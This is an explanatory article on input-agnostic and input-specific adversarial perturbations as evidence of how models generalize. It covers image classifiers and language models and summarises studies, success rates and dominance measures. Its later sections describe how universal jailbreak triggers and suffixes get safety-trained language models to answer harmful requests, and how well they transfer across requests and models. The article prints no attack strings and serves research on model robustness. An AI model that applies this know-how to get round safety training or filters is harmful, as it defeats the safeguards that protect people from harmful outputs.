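# Input-agnostic and input-specific adversarial failures as evidence about how models generalize

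## Two kinds of adversarial failure

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a machine-learning model's input that makes the model give a wrong answer, although a person would see no reason for the answer to change. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the example of a network that correctly labels a photograph of a panda but mislabels a copy that looks the same to the human eye. Some perturbations are input-specific, so a change computed for one photograph has little effect on another. Others are input-agnostic and work on many inputs. One faint pattern, added to thousands of photographs, can change the label on most of them, and one short string can do the same to thousands of texts.

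The two failures look alike in a single example, but they can have different causes. A weakness that most inputs share is evidence about the model as a whole, and so perhaps about what it learned in training.

### Models, training and generalization

A classifier assigns each input one label from a fixed list. For an image classifier the input is a long list of numbers, the brightness of every pixel in each color. Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, describe the usual construction. The network passes these numbers through a series of layers, each of them a simple function with adjustable numbers called weights, and the last layer produces one score per label. These scores are the logits. A formula called softmax turns the logits z₁ to zₙ into probabilities:

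probability of label k = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

The model's answer is the label with the highest probability. A classifier therefore divides the space of all possible inputs into regions, each with one label, and the surface where two regions meet is the decision boundary. Changing the model's answer for an input means moving the input across that boundary.

A language model does a similar job repeatedly. Its input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. The *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) define its output as a probability distribution over all the tokens in its vocabulary for the next token. To write a text, a program picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) treats next-token prediction as a sequence of classification problems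 over the vocabulary. Networks of the same family can also classify whole texts, for example by judging whether one sentence follows from another, a task described in *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025).

Much of what researchers know about adversarial failures comes from images and applies only partly to text, because a pixel's value can change slightly but tokens are discrete. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues expect the geometry of the image results to hold for language only where distances in the model's internal representation of words are meaningful.

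Training sets a model's weights by lowering a loss function, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer. Gradient descent calculates which small change to each weight would lower the loss, takes a small step in that direction, and repeats this many times. Developers want a low average loss over all the inputs the model could receive, but training can only lower the average loss on a finite sample. The difference between these two averages is the generalization gap. A search for adversarial perturbations uses the same calculus, but holds the weights fixed and changes the input to raise the loss.

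To estimate the gap, developers hold out a random part of the data and test on it. Because the held-out data is of the same kind as the training data, this test can miss failures on other kinds of data. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but no better than guessing when the positions were mixed, because it had learned the objects' positions rather than their shapes. Counting white pixels would also have been enough to pass the original test, since the moons were smaller.

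Adversarial inputs are also a different kind of data. Photographs practically never contain the computed pattern, so a network can score perfectly on a random test set and still misclassify the perturbed copy of every image in it. Neither kind of adversarial failure contradicts a small generalization gap. It remains open whether the model has generalized in the wider sense of learning the intended rule.

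### The order of the quantifiers

Write f(x) for the label that the model gives to the input x, and ε for the largest change that still counts as small. The two failures then differ only in what comes first:

- Input-specific: for nearly every x there is a change r, no larger than ε, with f(x + r) ≠ f(x).
- Universal: there is a change v, no larger than ε, such that f(x + v) ≠ f(x) for most x.

An input-specific perturbation r can depend on the input x, because whoever computes it has seen x. A universal, or input-agnostic, perturbation v must be chosen before the input is known. Claiming that one v works across inputs is therefore stronger than claiming that each input has some r that works. A trigger is a universal perturbation made of text, a short string that someone adds to any input.

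How universal a perturbation is depends on its success rate:

success rate of v = (number of tested inputs x with f(x + v) ≠ f(x)) / (number of tested inputs)

If the aim is one particular wrong label t, the numerator instead counts the inputs with f(x + v) = t. In *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) note that no natural cutoff separates universal perturbations from others, and that the cutoff depends on context. They call the inputs used to compute v the base set and its size K. When K = 1, the computation is the same as for an input-specific perturbation, so the two kinds lie at opposite ends of a scale. The rate that matters is measured on inputs outside the base set.

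If a universal perturbation v changes the model's label for an input x, then v is also an input-specific perturbation for x. A success rate of 80% therefore means that at least 80% of the tested inputs have an input-specific perturbation no larger than v.

Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018), in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, put the same relation in terms of the average loss:

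loss without perturbation ≤ worst loss with one common perturbation ≤ loss with the worst perturbation for each input

The left inequality holds because the common perturbation may be zero. The right one holds because an adversary who can choose a new perturbation for each input can also choose the same one every time, and so can do at least as much damage. Adversarial training, which trains a model on its own input-specific adversarial examples, therefore also lowers an upper bound on the universal loss.

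Input-specific failures do not imply an input-agnostic one, because every input may have its own small change that makes the model fail even if no single change works for many inputs.

### A circle and a straight line

Suppose a model gives one label to points inside a circle of radius 1 and another to points outside it. Points spread evenly around a circle of radius 0.9 with the same center are each 0.1 from the boundary, and the shortest path across it runs directly away from the center. Shifting each point by just over 0.1 in its own outward direction moves all of them across.

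Now use one shift for all the points and make it twice as long, 0.2. Let θ be the angle between the direction of the shift and the direction in which a point lies from the center. After the shift, the point's distance d from the center satisfies

d² = 0.9² + 0.2² + 2 · 0.9 · 0.2 · cos θ = 0.85 + 0.36 cos θ

The point has crossed if d² is greater than 1, which requires cos θ > 0.417, or an angle below about 65 degrees. Counting both sides, that covers about 131 degrees of the circle, or 36% of the points. The rest stay inside. To move all of them across, the common shift would have to be longer than 1.9, which is more than the circle's width.

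The difference grows with the number of dimensions. If the circle of radius 0.9 becomes a sphere in 100 dimensions and the boundary a sphere of radius 1, each point can still cross with a shift of 0.1 in its own direction. But a common shift of 0.2 takes fewer than one point in ten thousand across the boundary, because almost every point lies nearly at right angles to any given direction. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) uses a similar task, in which the model must tell which of two concentric spheres in many dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, a point is on.

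If the boundary is straight instead, and all the points lie on one side of it at a distance of 0.1, a single shift of just over 0.1 perpendicular to the boundary moves them all across. The points are no closer to the boundary than they were on the circle, but their shortest paths across it are now parallel.

However, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) point out in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* that when a straight boundary separates two classes of equal size, a single vector can change the labels of only half the points. The shift that moves one class across the boundary moves the other further from it, so changing the other half's labels requires the same vector with its sign reversed.

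A real classifier with a straight boundary behaves this way. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) took a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. They changed each pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1. Whether a pixel went up or down depended on the sign of the model's weight for it, and the directions were reversed between the two digits, so the pattern depended only on which digit the image showed. The error rate rose to 99%, although people could still read the digits.

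Their explanation is that many small changes add up. If the input consists of n numbers and the weights have an average magnitude m, changing each number by ε, with the right sign, moves the score by εmn. The effect on the score therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though no single pixel changes by more than ε.

### How universal perturbations were first found

The input-specific failure was discovered first. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported that for every network they studied and every sample they tried, they could find a barely visible change that made the network misclassify the image. Random noise strong enough to make handwritten digits hardly readable still left about half of them correctly classified, while computed changes roughly a sixteenth as strong left none.

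Goodfellow and colleagues then argued that the direction of a perturbation matters more than its exact starting point, and concluded that perturbations should carry over from one clean image to another. In *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016, published at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2017), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues showed how widely perturbations can carry over in deep networks. They looked for one pattern that would change the label on most natural photographs.

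The procedure starts with an empty pattern and goes through the base set one image at a time. If the current pattern doesn't already change an image's label, the procedure adds the smallest further change that does, then trims the pattern back to the size limit. It repeats the pass until the pattern changes the label on a large enough share of the base set.

The base set held 10,000 training images from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes, so about ten images per class. The size limit took one of two forms. One capped the total length of the pattern at 2,000, where an average image has a length of about 50,000. The other capped the change to any single pixel value at 10, where the largest value in an average image is about 250. Both come to about 4%, and the patterns are almost invisible. On 50,000 images outside the base set, the success rates were these:

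| Network | Limit on total length | Limit on each pixel |
|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 85.6% | 93.3% |
| VGG-F | 87.0% | 93.7% |
| VGG-16 | 90.3% | 78.3% |
| VGG-19 | 84.5% | 77.8% |
| GoogLeNet | 82.0% | 78.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 88.5% | 84.0% |

The rates count every changed label, including those on images that the network had already mislabeled, though this makes little difference to the results. The rates on the base set were within two and a half percentage points of those in the table, so the patterns had not merely fitted that set. Even a pattern computed from 500 images, fewer than the number of classes, changed GoogLeNet's label on more than 30% of new images.

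The most informative result in the paper is the comparison with random noise. On CaffeNet, random patterns of length 2,000 changed the label on only 10% of the images, while the universal pattern changed it on 85%. If the boundaries near different photographs were unrelated, the best common pattern would need to be about as long as random noise needs to be, which is around 20,000 for most images. The universal pattern worked at a tenth of that length. The networks therefore resembled the straight line more than the circle, because the small changes that pushed different images across the boundary had much in common.

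Each network had more than one such pattern. Reordering the base set produced new patterns that barely overlapped with the old ones. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained VGG-F further on images carrying ten of its own universal patterns, a newly computed pattern still succeeded on 76.2% of images, down from 93.7%. Repeating the process brought no further improvement.

These networks are now outdated, but the failure also occurs in other models. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes universal perturbations that researchers have since found for systems that locate or outline objects in images. In *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) computed one faint pattern for UNI2-h, a large model that turns images of human tissue into features for diagnosis. Adding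 the pattern reduced the accuracy of a classifier built on those features to 12.27%, about the same as guessing among the nine tissue classes. It also lowered the accuracy of six other models that were not used to compute it.

### Three readings of the same fact

So one fixed change can alter a model's answer on most inputs. What does that show about what the model has learned?

An input-agnostic failure may mean that the model uses a shallow rule. Mirroring every image left to right would make the network that sorted stars from moons by position fail on all of them, because every star would then be where the moons were in training. Goodfellow and colleagues leaned toward this reading of adversarial examples in general. They compared classifiers with excellent test scores to a Potemkin village, a facade that holds up only on natural data. Some triggers flip most answers of models trained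 to judge whether one sentence follows from another, which suggests that these models may also use a shallow rule. If a model does use one, it should also fail on unperturbed inputs where the shallow cue points to the wrong answer.

Alternatively, the model may have learned the task and still have a weakness. The classifier of 3s and 7s was right more than 98% of the time, yet a small perturbation in one direction moved a whole class across its boundary. In a 2017 analysis of deep networks, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues traced universal perturbations to directions in which the boundary curves around many inputs at once. Natural data might rarely move far in such directions, so the model could do well on many kinds of unfamiliar natural data and fail only when someone computes the perturbation.

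The remaining possibility mainly concerns language models, which developers train to respond to certain tokens in the same way regardless of the surrounding text. One example is the marker that shows where the user's message ends and the reply should begin. A string that triggers the same response as the marker would have a high success rate because the model learned the response it was trained to give. If so, the string should act through the same internal pathway as the marker, and blocking that pathway should weaken its effect.

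## How far one perturbation reaches across inputs, tasks and models

These readings lead to different expectations about where else a perturbation should work. A trigger that exploits a shallow rule should work on most inputs of that task, and perhaps on other models that learned from the same data, but there is no reason for it to work on a different task. A string that acts like the end-of-message marker should work whatever the user is asking, but only on models that learned a similar marker. "Universal" can therefore refer to at least four kinds of reach:

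- Inputs: the perturbation works on inputs outside the base set.
- Tasks and outputs: it works when the model has a different question to answer, or when someone wants a different wrong answer.
- Positions: it works wherever it stands in the input.
- Models: a perturbation found on one model also works on another. This is transfer.

All four are matters of degree, and studies usually measure success rates by varying one while holding the others fixed. Most trigger studies, for instance, add the string only at the end of the text, so their results show little about other positions.

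A perturbation can work on many inputs without transferring to another model. Suppose every input consists of two numbers, both +1 for one class and both −1 for the other. Model A uses only the first number and model B only the second, so both classify every input correctly. Subtracting 1.1 from the first number makes model A mislabel the entire +1 class but doesn't change model B's answers. Perturbations can also transfer between models without working across inputs. If two models share the same circular boundary, every input-specific perturbation transfers perfectly between them, even though no small common shift moves most of the points across the boundary.

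### Strings that change the right answer

The condition f(x + v) ≠ f(x) suits faint patterns on photographs because they don't change the right answer, but adding words to a text often does. Adding "none of this is true" to a statement reverses what a reader should conclude from it, so a model that changes its answer every time is working properly. A text trigger should therefore meet a stricter test. It must leave the right answer y(x) unchanged, so that y(x + v) = y(x), and it must change the model's answer from right to wrong.

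Liu, Wang and Xiao (2026) enforce the first half of this test in *FlipJev*, a study of Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text. They use a list of forbidden words to keep their strings from naming the subject of the question. For example, a string for a question about sports cannot contain the word "team".

A string can also be an instruction. If a user adds "answer in French" to a question, the reply should change every time, but the same words inside a web page that the model is summarizing should have no effect. Whether the change counts as a failure depends on who wrote the string and whether the model should follow that person's instructions. Liang, Li and Yu (2024), in *Universal and Context-Independent Triggers for Precise Control of LLM Outputs*, looked for triggers that make a model output any chosen text, regardless of the context or the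 trigger's position in the user's input. Such a trigger works across many inputs, but it acts much like a command, so it may show more about how the model determines whose instructions to follow than about whether it learned a task.

Some triggers don't work like commands. Liu and colleagues ran 10,240 paired tests in which they ordered Jev to give the wrong answer, either plainly or in one of several common disguises, and none of its correct answers changed. Strings that contained no order did change its answers.

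Sometimes the string replaces the input, as when someone submits one fixed text to an automated judge in place of an answer. A constant input gets a constant output, so a success rate is informative only if another part of the input varies, such as the question the judge sees.

A perturbation may also work on only one class, so a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing which inputs it covers. If ten classes are equally common, a pattern that changes the label of every image in one class, and of no other images, has a success rate of 100% on that class but 10% overall. That is no better than random noise achieved on CaffeNet.

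### An irrelevant sentence in a mathematics problem

Some triggers make errors more common without producing any particular wrong answer. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) tested this on mathematics problems. DeepSeek V3, a relatively cheap model, had solved 1,618 of 2,000 problems. The researchers had a language model add distracting text to make V3 fail, and it then failed on 574 of the problems it had solved. DeepSeek R1, which reasons step by step before it answers, also failed on 114 of those altered problems.

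People then checked the altered problems by hand. Only 60% still meant the same as the originals, and the model got about 80% of those wrong. So a little under half of the apparent failures were real.

From this material Rajeev and colleagues picked three additions that fit any problem: advice to save part of one's earnings, a remark that cats sleep for most of their lives, and a question about whether the answer might be around a certain number. They added each one to 225 problems and tested R1 and a smaller model trained on R1's outputs. The table gives the error rates. The smaller model's baseline is calculated from the reported multiple.

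| Model | Errors without a trigger | Problems on which any of the three triggers caused an error | Increase for each trigger alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 1.50% | 4.50% | 1.7, 1.0 and 2.0 times |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | about 2.8% | 8.00% | 1.94, 1.24 and 1.24 times |

The paper's main claim is that the triggers make errors about three times as likely, but its combined figures count a problem if any of the three triggers misled the model. This gives the model three chances to fail, so chance alone could account for the combined figures. If the chance of an error in a single attempt is 1.50%, three attempts without any trigger would produce at least one error on up to 1 − 0.985³ = 4.4% of the problems. The same calculation gives 8.2% for the smaller model.

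The increases for single triggers are a fairer measure. They imply an error rate for R1 of 1.5% to 3%, or about three to seven of the 225 problems. If the columns follow the order in which the paper introduces the triggers, the remark about cats had no effect on R1, although according to the abstract it more than doubles the error rate.

Two of the paper's examples also show that it is hard to define which additions are irrelevant and which answers are failures. One problem asks what monthly revenue a shop needs to recover $25,000 in ten months, with expenses of $1,500 a month. The answer is $4,000. When advice to save at least 20% of one's earnings was added, the model answered $4,625, which is correct if the owner sets aside a fifth of the profit. The model seems to have treated the advice as part of the problem. In the other example, about two people's weights, the answer changed from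 171.43 to 160, which is the correct answer to the problem as printed.

### Triggers that reach new requests but not new models

Much of the research on language models concerns jailbreaks, inputs that get a safety-trained model to comply with a harmful request. After a 2023 paper by Zou and colleagues, many researchers believed that a jailbreak string found on one model would generally work on others. *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) tested this on 13 open models.

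They used 25 harmful requests to compute three triggers for each source model or group of models. A separate model judged whether the responses were harmful. For each trigger, they report how much it raised the share of harmful responses above the share without it, which avoids counting requests that the model would have answered anyway as successes for the trigger.

The triggers transferred inconsistently. Some found on Vicuna, a fine-tuned open model, also worked on Guanaco-7B and MPT-7B-Chat, but the average increase on Gemma-7B, Llama2-7B-Chat and one version of Starling-7B was zero. Triggers didn't transfer reliably even between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2.

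Developers had trained the most resistant models with preference optimization, which uses judgments about which of several responses is better. The more vulnerable models had learned to refuse only through supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example responses.

The closest comparison is between Llama2-7B-Chat and a model that Meade and colleagues made by fine-tuning the same base model on Llama2-7B-Chat's responses. In tests without triggers, the two were almost equally safe. Across five sets of requests, the original gave no harmful responses and the copy gave them in 0.20% of cases on average. But a search for triggers broke the copy's safety training within the first few steps, while the original was much harder to break. This does not prove that preference optimization caused the difference, because the two models also learned from different data.

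On the fine-tuned models, the triggers worked well on new requests. In all four such models for which Meade and colleagues show results, the increase was larger on 25 new requests than on the 25 used to find the trigger. The triggers also worked on requests about other subjects, such as tax fraud and hate speech. The test requests were all of similar length, so the triggers may work less well on longer ones.

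So the word "universal" in the paper's title is about models. Across inputs, many of the same triggers were universal by any reasonable standard.

A trigger can also fail to transfer because the search did not find one that works well even on the source model. On Llama2-13B-Chat, triggers computed for that model raised the share of harmful responses by only 4 percentage points on average, and two of the three had no effect after 24 hours of searching. Testing such triggers on other models can reveal little about transfer.

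### Suffixes computed for a single request

A trigger can work on other inputs even when nobody designs it to. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) tested four open models with 100 harmful requests. For each request they computed 100 suffixes, which are strings appended to the request, giving 10,000 per model. Each suffix had a base set of one request (K = 1), and they tried it on the other 99.

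Many suffixes worked on requests that were not used to find them, and some of these suffixes failed on the requests that were used. Success depended on both the suffix and the request, as some suffixes worked on many requests and some requests were vulnerable to many suffixes.

On every model, similarity of meaning between requests accounted for less than 5% of the variation in how successfully a suffix carried over from one to another. A better predictor was how far the suffix moved the model's internal state away from the state typical of harmful requests, which the model normally refuses. Together with two related measurements, this accounted for between 19% and 69% of the variation, depending on the model. These are correlations, but they suggest that the suffixes act more on the model's tendency to refuse all these requests than on what each request is about.

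Suffixes transferred mostly from Llama 3.2 to Qwen 2.5 and less often from Qwen to Llama, so a single transfer rate for a pair of models can be misleading.

In October 2026, Liu and colleagues reported that one suffix per dataset changed Jev's answer on 43% of unseen documents, while a limited search for each document succeeded on 32%. The difference reflects the search budgets, so it doesn't show that universal perturbations are easier to find than input-specific ones. The search for each document stopped after 2,000 queries, when the number of successes was still rising. The search for a common suffix could test 5,000 candidates on ten documents each.

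The same suffixes varied greatly in how well they worked on other tasks. On average, a suffix found for one question flipped Jev's answer on 18% of the documents when Jev was asked a different question, but one suffix flipped the answer on 90% to 100% of the documents on five other tasks.

### Changes to the input and changes inside the network

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) explains part of this variation by where a perturbation enters the model. Suppose a network turns the input x into an internal representation φ(x), a list of H numbers, and outputs w · φ(x), a weighted sum of these numbers. A second network uses the representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix. The matrices cancel, so both networks give the same output for every input, although their representations differ.

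Adding v to the input changes both networks' outputs equally, so this perturbation transfers perfectly. Adding a change δ to the representation moves the first network's output by w · δ but the second's by w · (Qδ). If Q is a random rotation and δ is the most damaging change of its size for the first network, the ratio of δ's effect on the second network to its effect on the first has mean zero and standard deviation 1/√H, where H is the number of values in the representation. When H is 4,096, the effect on the second network is typically less than 2% as large as the effect on the first, and it has the opposite sign half the time.

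The proof assumes that the two networks agree on every possible input. Separately trained networks agree mainly on the kind of data they were built for, which doesn't include nonsense strings. So the proof shows that input perturbations can transfer but doesn't guarantee it, which fits the mixed results of Meade and colleagues.

Gupta and colleagues trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting point. They used 20 images of one class to compute a single perturbation that pushed that class toward a chosen wrong label. When added to the images, it worked about as well, or slightly less well, on networks that weren't used to compute it. Perturbations computed for an internal layer rarely worked on other networks, with occasional exceptions at the earliest layer.

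Gupta and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models. They computed prefixes, each made of 80 internal vectors that do not correspond to any words, to make a model comply with harmful requests. The prefixes mostly failed on other models, but they consistently transferred among 13 versions of one Llama model that differed only in their further training. Given the same text, these versions had internal states that pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.9. The similarity between independently developed models was below 0.05.

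They also tested text strings on models that accept both text and images, computing each string on two models and trying it on 14 others. A single string's success rate ranged from 0% to 100% across these models, and tended to be higher on models built on the same underlying language model.

An internal perturbation can work on nearly every input to one network but on no other network. Such a perturbation would be evidence about how that network stores information, not necessarily about a flaw in the training data. A text string that works on several independently trained models is better evidence of something the models all learned.

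### Current models

Public reports don't show clearly how well nonsense strings still work on the leading models of 2026, because developers and official testers mostly report results for jailbreaks in general, including those that use ordinary language or long conversations. In June 2026, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) still wondered whether Anthropic had solved the problem of the 2023 suffixes. He pointed to the company's classifiers, separate models that screen for harmful content, as a relevant defense.

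Fixed prompts seem to work much less often than they used to. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test with a fixed set of prompts that automated attackers had written to break earlier models, so it in effect tests whether attacks transfer from older models to a newer one. Astra refused at high rates. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data, so the result reflects more than Astra having learned to recognize familiar attacks. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak prompts about cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

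Attacks that adapt to the model's responses are harder to stop than fixed ones. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) covered 7,826 harmful requests and four families of automated attack. The two models resisted almost all attempts to disguise a request in a fixed way, and most of the successful attacks kept revising the prompt. Such revision is closer to an input-specific search than to a trigger.

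Input-agnostic jailbreaks still exist. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that experts at the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, which worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. "Universal" here means across requests in one field, on one model. The Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that its testers have found weaknesses in every system they examined, though for some kinds of request, one of two models released six months apart took 40 times as much expert effort to break as the other. Willison notes that Anthropic says nobody has found a universal jailbreak for its Claude Mythos model.

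A jailbreak's success rate can fall because a filter blocks the string, even if the model would still respond to it in the same way. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI improved the safeguards around the model to cover more of the universal jailbreaks it had found. The jailbreak tests in Astra's system card are better evidence about the model itself, because OpenAI ran them without the production safeguards.

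## When the added pattern outweighs the input

A success rate measures how often a perturbation works, but not what it changes inside the model. A universal perturbation might push each input a short way across a nearby decision boundary and leave most of the model's response to that input unchanged, or its effect might be so strong that the input hardly matters. Dominance measures how far one part of the input, rather than the rest, determines the model's internal state or output. Researchers have measured it for patterns added to images and for strings added to text.

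### Comparing the logits

An image classifier accepts any grid of pixels, so it can process a perturbation on its own. *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2020) uses this to compare a network's logits for the image alone, the perturbation alone and the two added together. It compares the logits for all the labels because they give more information about the network's response than the top label alone.

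Their measure is the Pearson correlation coefficient. For two lists of logits u and v, with averages ū and v̄, it is

r = Σ (uₖ − ū)(vₖ − v̄) / √( Σ (uₖ − ū)² · Σ (vₖ − v̄)² )

where the sums run over all labels k. The value is 1 if the two lists rise and fall together in exact proportion, 0 if they have no linear relation, and −1 if one rises exactly as the other falls.

Here is an invented example with four labels. The last two columns compare the logits of each perturbed image with those of the original image and the added pattern.

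| Input | Dog | Cat | Boat | Clock | r with the image | r with the perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image alone | 6 | 2 | −3 | −5 | | |
| Universal pattern alone | 1 | −5 | 7 | −3 | | |
| Image plus universal pattern | 2 | −4 | 6 | −4 | 0.08 | 0.98 |
| Input-specific perturbation alone | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | | |
| Image plus input-specific perturbation | 4 | 5 | −4 | −5 | 0.91 | −0.11 |

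Each row averages zero, which simplifies the formula. For the universal pattern and the image with that pattern added, r = (1·2 + 5·4 + 7·6 + 3·4) / √(84 · 72) = 76 / 77.8 = 0.98.

Both perturbations change the label. When the universal pattern is added to the dog image, the network responds almost as it does to the pattern alone. The input-specific perturbation leaves the response to the original image largely unchanged and only raises "cat" slightly above "dog".

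Zhang and colleagues tested whether the correlation tracks what the network does by adding the two photographs in each of 1,000 random pairs and giving the sums to VGG-19. In 445 pairs, VGG-19 gave the sum the label of one of the two photographs, and 96% of the time that photograph had the higher correlation. In the other 555 pairs, it gave the sum a third label. The two correlations were closer together in these pairs, averaging 0.63 and 0.33, compared with 0.74 and 0.27 in the first group.

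Zhang and colleagues then replaced one photograph with a perturbation. Random noise left the network's response to the image mostly unchanged, with a correlation of 0.91 at a moderate noise level. When they instead used a universal pattern computed to make the network classify every image as a "sea lion", the logits of the perturbed image followed those of the pattern, and their correlation with the logits of the clean image was close to zero. They concluded that the image acts like noise added to the pattern.

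Input-specific perturbations showed no such independent signal. The logits for the perturbation alone correlated only weakly with those for the perturbed image, which stayed closer to the clean image's logits even though the predicted label had changed. Such a perturbation seems to produce evidence for the wrong label only when added to the image it was computed for.

The main analysis uses one photograph, one network and one target label, with further examples in a supplement. Requiring a target label also favors the result, because a pattern that produces "sea lion" by itself is an obvious way to produce "sea lion" on every image. When Zhang and colleagues required only that the label change, the universal pattern still outweighed the image, but by less.

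*Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (2023) used more images than the earlier work and reported that the average logits over all the perturbed images in a training set resemble the logits of the pattern alone. However, averaging cancels much of what differs between images, so this result does not show that the pattern dominates in each one.

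In a follow-up, *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Through the Lens of Deep Steganography* (2021), Zhang, Benz and colleagues used 100 images to study each layer of VGG-19. They measured the cosine similarity between the network's features for the perturbed image and its features for the clean image and for the perturbation alone. In the first few layers, the perturbed image's features were closer to those of the clean image. In later layers, their similarity to the universal perturbation's features was about 0.75. For input-specific perturbations, that similarity stayed near zero in every layer.

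### Universal patterns that do not dominate

If an added pattern fully determined a network's output, the network would give every image containing the pattern the same label it gives the pattern alone. Ye, Qin and colleagues (2021), in *Dominant Patterns*, call the share of images that get this label the dominance ratio. They searched for faint patterns with a high ratio and found one for each of the four networks they examined in detail. VGG-19 labeled its pattern "common iguana" with almost 100% confidence, and gave the same label to 92.93% of the photographs with the pattern added. For the other three networks, the ratio was between 77% and 85%.

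Across 10,000 test images, VGG-19's features moved steadily from those of the photograph toward those of the pattern, and the change was complete before the final layers, which assign the label. Ye and colleagues tested this by keeping the network's image-processing layers fixed and retraining only the final layers to sort small pictures into ten classes. The retrained network was 87% accurate, but adding the old pattern made it label 99.99% of the pictures "frog". The new final layers weren't used in the search for the pattern, so its effect must arise earlier in the network.

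Ye and colleagues searched for patterns that dominate the input, so their patterns show only that dominance is possible. Other universal patterns on VGG-19 show much less dominance. The table compares patterns from Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2016), Poursaeed and colleagues (2018, generated by a second trained network), Zhang and colleagues (2020), and Ye and colleagues (2021).

| Method | Images whose label changed | Images that received the most common label |
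|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 77.80% | 15.67% |
| 2018 | 80.10% | 8.09% |
| 2020 | 94.98% | 87.30% |
| 2021 | 97.45% | 92.93% |

With the 2016 patterns added, the images ended up with many different labels, so the patterns did not replace the images' content with one fixed signal. The five most common labels covered 35% of the images, far more than an even spread over 1,000 classes would give. The patterns therefore favor certain labels, but the photograph still strongly affects which wrong label it gets. These patterns are closer to the shared shift across a straight boundary, which moves every point but keeps the differences between them.

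Dominance also depends on the network, and a pattern that dominates the input on one network may only disrupt the labels on another. In the 2020 experiments, a "sea lion" pattern computed for ResNet-152 made that network label 70% of images "sea lion". On four other networks, it changed between 42% and 55% of the labels but made them label fewer than 2% of images "sea lion".

### Why a faint pattern can outweigh a photograph

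A universal pattern too weak for people to notice can affect a network's output more than the photograph it is added to. Zhang and colleagues (2021) attribute this to fine detail. Most of the contrast in a natural photograph lies in broad shapes and smooth areas, while universal patterns consist mainly of rapid changes from one pixel to the next, and the networks respond strongly to these changes.

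The test used hybrid images, which combine the broad shapes of one photograph with the fine detail of another. To people, a hybrid looks like the photograph that supplied the broad shapes. At one setting of the filter that separates the two, VGG-19 correctly labeled 23% of images from their fine detail alone and 16% from their broad shapes alone, so it could make some use of both. When the two came from different photographs, the network's label matched the fine-detail photograph 16% of the time and the other photograph less than 1% of the time. Because the fine detail in these hybrids comes from ordinary photographs and not from an adversarial search, the imbalance is part of how the network handles natural images.

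Changes to the patterns themselves support the same conclusion. Smoothing a universal pattern lowered its success rate, while removing its broad shapes and keeping the fine detail reduced the rate on VGG-19 only from 94.4% to 90.1%.

The account also predicts that images with plenty of fine detail should be harder to outweigh, and Zhang and colleagues found this. A universal pattern with the target "red panda" succeeded on all images of the most vulnerable classes, such as plain white washbasins, but on only about 40% of images of the most resistant ones, which include peacocks with their repetitive feathers. After the pattern was added, the features of highly detailed images in a middle layer of the network had a similarity of about 0.9 to their original values, compared with about zero for images with little detail.

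All these experiments used pre-2018 designs of convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. Other kinds of network may rely less on fine detail.

### How a suffix can influence a reply

A suffix occupies its own positions in the text instead of being mixed into the request, so a language model needs a different measure. In *Unleashing the Unseen*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) at first still used the original correlation test, applying it to a language model's final internal state. They found that even suffixes computed for a single request carried a strong signal of their own, unlike input-specific image perturbations. This may help to explain why many of the single-request suffixes that Ball and colleagues studied also worked on other requests.

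A language model keeps a separate internal state for each token and updates these states layer by layer. Within a layer, attention is the only step that moves information between tokens. For each token, it assigns every earlier token a weight between 0 and 1, multiplies a transformed copy of that earlier token's state by the weight, and adds up the results. A token's state therefore never depends on the tokens after it.

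A few tokens, called chat-template tokens, separate the user's message from the reply, and one of them marks the end of the message. When a request has a suffix, the order is therefore request, suffix, template tokens, reply. The model's state at the last template token determines the first word of the reply.

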